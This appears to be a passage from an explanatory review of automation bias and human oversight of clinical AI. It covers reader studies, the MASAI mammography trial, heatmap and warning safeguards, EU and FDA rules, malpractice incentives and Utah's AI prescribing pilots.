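The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Experts crossed that line to agree with the AI 67 times, which made 38 estimates incorrect and 29 correct. But their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, a statistically significant improvement. Whether the tool helped therefore depends on whether small gains in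 precision matter beyond the 25% cutoff.

In each round, the experts had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images. Overturned judgements were no more frequent under time pressure, at 19 out of 280 in both conditions. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as greater severity, but with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general, as the average weight of advice, in a slightly modified form, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

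When clinicians change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing AI advice, automation bias may not be the cause. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so at most 13 came from following wrong advice.

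The same study shows that rejecting good advice also leads to errors. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time (16 errors). They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time (71 errors), although the AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71 cases.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

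The best evidence that AI can help on balance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

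In a breast cancer screening trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not bring more false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the results ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

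These results are much stronger evidence about ordinary screening than the reader experiments. The women were real patients, the AI made errors at its usual rate, and the researchers counted cancers that appeared later, called interval cancers. If reliance on the AI had caused more missed cancers than its help prevented, interval cancers should have increased, but there was no sign that they did.

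The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. It also tested a whole way of organising screening, so it cannot show how often radiologists overlooked a cancer because the AI had scored it low.

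### Doctors who give AI too little weight

Radiologists can also rely on AI too little. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on AI recommendations, explains that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, a tendency called automation neglect. They also overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own.

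Agreement between two opinions is less informative when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI reports a high probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. The radiologist should become only a little more confident, but someone who ignores that both opinions rest on the same shadow will count it twice. A person can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still become overconfident when it agrees with them.

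*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a similar example with a language model. It compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez's review, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4.

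*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which doctors wrote much the same notes whether or not they had the chatbot's help. This suggests that they did not simply adopt its assessments, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

### How AI can help overall and still mislead

The same habit can lead clinicians both to give AI too little weight and to follow its errors. The pathology experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate 0.55. Poor advice influenced them less, but it still had some effect. Someone who always moves about halfway toward the advice will gain too little from an excellent estimate and take on about half the error of a terrible one. They lack a way to tell the two apart, as Goddard's doctors apparently did with prescriptions.

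AI can also benefit clinicians overall even if they defer to its wrong advice, because good advice can outnumber bad, as it did in Goddard's experiment. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane contrasts Taib's results with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in detecting cancer. Pesapane thinks the human reader explains the difference. But the two findings are compatible, because Taib's 32-point fall concerns only cancers that the AI missed, while the other study reports overall detection.

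Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI fails to mark 10 of the cancers. Suppose also that using it lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on those 10 and raises it by 5 points on the other 90:

90 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.32 = 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3 more cancers caught

In Taib's test set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. With that mix, the same readers would do worse with AI:

65 × 0.05 − 35 × 0.32 = 3.3 − 11.2 = about 8 fewer cancers caught

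Researchers include so many errors because they need enough to study. At the natural rate, ten readers might see almost none in 60 cases. The total harm in such a test therefore depends on the researchers' choice of cases and cannot be used to estimate harm in a clinic.

Even after correcting for the AI's real error rate, the 32-point figure might be different in practice. Readers who see an AI fail repeatedly may become warier of it, in which case the test would understate their usual reliance. In screening, where cancer is rare, a reader who expects a normal mammogram may also be more easily reassured by a lack of marks. On the other hand, readers may take more care with real patients than in an experiment, where no patient is at risk. The effect also depends on which cancers the AI misses. Unaided readers caught 71% of the missed cancers in Taib's set, but a clinic's AI may, like CAD,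 tend to miss the cancers that people miss. It would then cause readers to miss fewer cancers that they would have caught on their own.

Hospital records have natural error rates, but they often don't show whether clinicians were right to accept the AI's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of these findings, and others almost none. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking it as carefully. To tell which, researchers would need the true diagnosis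 even when the radiologist and the AI agreed, and clinicians seldom have a reason to investigate those cases further.

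## Can a doctor's review catch the AI's errors?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's errors, but fewer than the main argument for human oversight implies, because they are more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. Human oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's output and can overrule it, and the argument is that a mistake by the AI should then harm a patient only if the clinician's judgement fails too. In small experiments, some safeguards have reduced clinicians' tendency to err when the AI does, but none has removed it.

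### Two checks that fail together

The chance that both checks fail is:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician wrong given that the AI is wrong)

The last term may be higher than the clinician's overall error rate, because the clinician may do worse on the cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%. If the radiologist is worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses than the rest, more than 2% (10% × 20%) will get past both.

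A doctor's review may not catch the AI's errors, for two reasons. First, cancers that are hard for software to detect tend to be hard for people too, as Taylor's CAD trial showed. Second, seeing the AI's output can change the reader's own judgement, an effect called automation bias. Readers might overcome automation bias by taking more care, but a nearly invisible cancer would still be hard to see.

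As an illustration, suppose that an AI misses 10% of cancers. In Taib's eye-tracking study, readers missed a median of 29% of the AI's missed cancers when they read unaided and 61% when they used the AI. Applying those rates gives the share of all cancers that both the AI and the reader miss:

Reader works unaided: 10% × 29% = 2.9%

Reader sees the AI's output: 10% × 61% = 6.1%

On these figures, showing readers the AI's output more than doubles the number of cancers that both the AI and the reader miss. The calculation leaves out the cancers that AI helps readers find, so it does not show that screening would be better without AI. Readers who saw the output still caught 39% of the AI's misses, or 3.9% of all cancers in this example, so review is not useless.

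### Heatmaps

One proposed safeguard is to show clinicians the basis for the AI's advice. Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, using heatmaps that colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with the AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and then with both the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

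| When the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion | Followed wrong advice without a heatmap | Followed wrong advice with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before making a decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After an initial reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps seem to have halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. The radiologists still benefited from good advice, with 90.1% accuracy on the unaltered cases when using AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

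The real benefit is probably smaller. The researchers' adjusted analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.56 for cases in which the AI's suggestion came first, which would lower the starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. The radiologists also all seem to have done the heatmap session last, so they were seeing the same mammograms for the third time.

The way the researchers created the errors may matter even more. They changed the suggested category, but if they kept the AI's original heatmap, the two may not have matched, and an alert radiologist could have noticed. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap and the wrong category come from the same calculation, so a bright patch over harmless tissue could make the mistake more convincing. The study also had only six readers, and half of its mammograms showed cancer. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that heatmaps would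 work as well in a clinic.

### Warnings

A cheaper safeguard is to tell people that the software makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such warnings in three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 participants who had no training in reading mammograms. Participants learned to recognise a few example masses, then looked for these in mammograms, some of which had a red box marking a suspicious area. When a mass was present, the box marked it 60% of the time, marked the wrong place 20% of the time, and was missing the other 20%.

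In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. In the second experiment, one group read a much blunter warning that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other group read instructions to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They did not miss noticeably more of the cancers that the boxes marked correctly.

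The third experiment repeated the second, but with cancer in 10% of the images instead of half. The blunt warning again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced missed cancers. This is discouraging for screening, where cancer is even rarer.

Even the successful result is hard to apply. The comparison group was told to use the boxes, so the difference may partly reflect extra reliance in that group. A hospital also couldn't realistically buy software and then order its staff to ignore it. When a cancer had no box, the closest match to a cancer that an AI misses, the warning made no detectable difference in either experiment. Clinicians might respond better than untrained volunteers, but in the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of AI training did not remove the effect of wrong advice. Goddard's review suggested showing a confidence level with each piece of advice, which could at least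 help a busy doctor decide which advice to check.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians could also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. CAD's makers intended readers to examine the films before the prompts. In a 2022 experiment by Kunar, cited by Kunar and Watson, people missed fewer cancers when the prompts appeared after a first search instead of alongside the image.

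However, doctors who first judge a case themselves still sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. In the heatmap study, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often after an initial reading (33.9%) as when they saw the advice first (36.1%). The 33.9% may be too low, because it is the share of all 180 cases in which the radiologist changed a correct first reading, and those cases probably include some where the first reading was already wrong. The doctors in Goddard's experiment typed a prescription before seeing any advice, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

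Recording a first judgement also prevents a reader from waiting to see what the software marks before deciding, and it leaves evidence of how often the AI changes people's decisions. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and any disagreement goes to arbitration. A clinic could handle disagreements between a radiologist's first reading and the AI in the same way, so that neither result would automatically override the other. The experiments above did not test this arrangement, and it would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

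### European rules

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act's rules on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware that they may come to trust the output automatically or too much.

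Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, judging by Kunar and Watson's milder warning. The broader requirement of effective oversight could do more if, for example, regulators expected providers to show that clinicians catch a reasonable share of the system's errors, but the article does not set such a test. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but there is no equivalent rule for a diagnosis.

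These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Most medical AI will count as high-risk because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The duties were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

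They may not apply in full even then. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a limited role.

### American rules

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on how it interprets the exemption. The agency recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also wants the software to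 show any gaps in a particular patient's data, such as a missing test result.

In the guidance, the FDA also argues that urgency makes automation bias worse because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot qualify for the exemption. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA treated urgent decisions in much the same way in the previous version, from 2022, but under a different criterion, and it still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

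The FDA cites one conference paper from 2004 for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The medical evidence is mixed. In Rosbach's pathology study, time pressure made experts rely on the AI slightly more, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. The FDA's rule doesn't depend entirely on the claim about bias, because a doctor who has no time to read the basis for a recommendation cannot review it.

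The more serious weakness is that clinicians may not check advice even when they can. The students in Lyell's experiment could check every alert against a drug reference, yet they missed more unsafe medicines when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. Alerts about drug interactions can qualify for the exemption, but software that analyses medical images or ECG tracings cannot, so AI for mammograms remains a regulated device. For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's, so there may be no other check if the clinician defers to the software.

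### The legal risk of disagreeing

Fear of a lawsuit may also discourage doctors from overruling AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports on mock-jury research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The jurors considered invented cases in which a radiologist missed something that AI had flagged. 72.9% sided with the patient when it was a brain bleed, and 78.7% did when it was a lung cancer. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

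These incentives depend on whether the AI flags a finding or misses one. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning takes a legal risk, so ordering another scan may be the safest course even when the warning looks false. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. A radiologist who finds a cancer that the AI missed does not face the same risk, and one who also misses it can point out that the AI did too. This probably leads to more commission errors and less pressure to prevent omission errors. The incentives might also help explain why radiologists in the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied rejected fewer and fewer of the AI's positive findings.

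Mock juries may not behave like real ones, and there are few legal precedents. The two cases involved only doctors who were wrong to disagree with the AI. Doctors who rightly dismiss a false alarm are unlikely to end up in court, so jurors will rarely hear about the AI's mistakes unless someone tells them. When the researchers gave jurors the AI's error rate, fewer ruled against the doctor. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's malpractice risk, which would give doctors a reason to review carefully if they have time.

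### Utah's staged review

In a Utah pilot, physician review becomes lighter over time. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

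Starting with close supervision of a low-risk treatment makes sense. The early reviews protect the first patients and provide evidence about whether the AI is safe enough for lighter review. If physicians defer to the AI, their reviews will make it look safer than it is.

The number of patients reviewed is also small. If physicians would notice every serious error and find none in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If they would notice only half of the serious errors, the limit rises to about 6%.

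In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

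The 9% disagreement shows that these physicians did not approve everything, but an agreement rate cannot be used to work out how many errors they missed. If 10% of an AI's prescriptions are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error and accepts everything else will agree with the AI 90% of the time. A reviewer who rejects one prescription in ten at random will also agree 90% of the time, but will miss about nine-tenths of the errors.

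A pilot could test for deference by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, while others review the AI's prescriptions. If the first group differs from the AI much more often than the second group rejects its prescriptions, the second group may be deferring. But acne often has several reasonable treatments, and a physician may rightly approve one they would not have chosen, so independent experts would have to judge which prescriptions were unacceptable.

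A more direct test would be to add deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and count how many the physicians catch. The pilot should also follow up with patients, including those to whom the AI gave no prescription, because a reviewer who looks only at prescriptions can't tell when the AI has wrongly turned someone away.

### When review is worth keeping

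Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting correct output. If all errors are equally serious, the net benefit of review is:

P(AI wrong) × P(clinician corrects it) − P(AI right) × P(clinician wrongly overrules it)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians correct 39% of its errors, the rate in Taib's study. Review then fixes 3.9 errors per 100 cases, but it adds more errors than it fixes if clinicians wrongly overrule more than about 4.3% of the 90 correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.4%. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about overruling the AI as it improves. That may be difficult, since clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis in the ear-disease study were usually wrong.

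However, errors are rarely equally serious. Wrongly overruling the AI may lead to an unnecessary scan, while accepting its mistake may leave a cancer untreated. In that case, review can be worthwhile even if it introduces more errors than it removes. Clinicians may also have information about a patient that the AI lacks.

An AI's accuracy can also change, for example after an update or when a clinic starts treating a different group of patients. Routine review may not reveal such a change, since some of the readers in Alberdi's 2004 experiment did not notice that CAD was missing far more cancers than before. Doctors would be more likely to detect it if they regularly judged a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, although this would not protect patients outside the sample.
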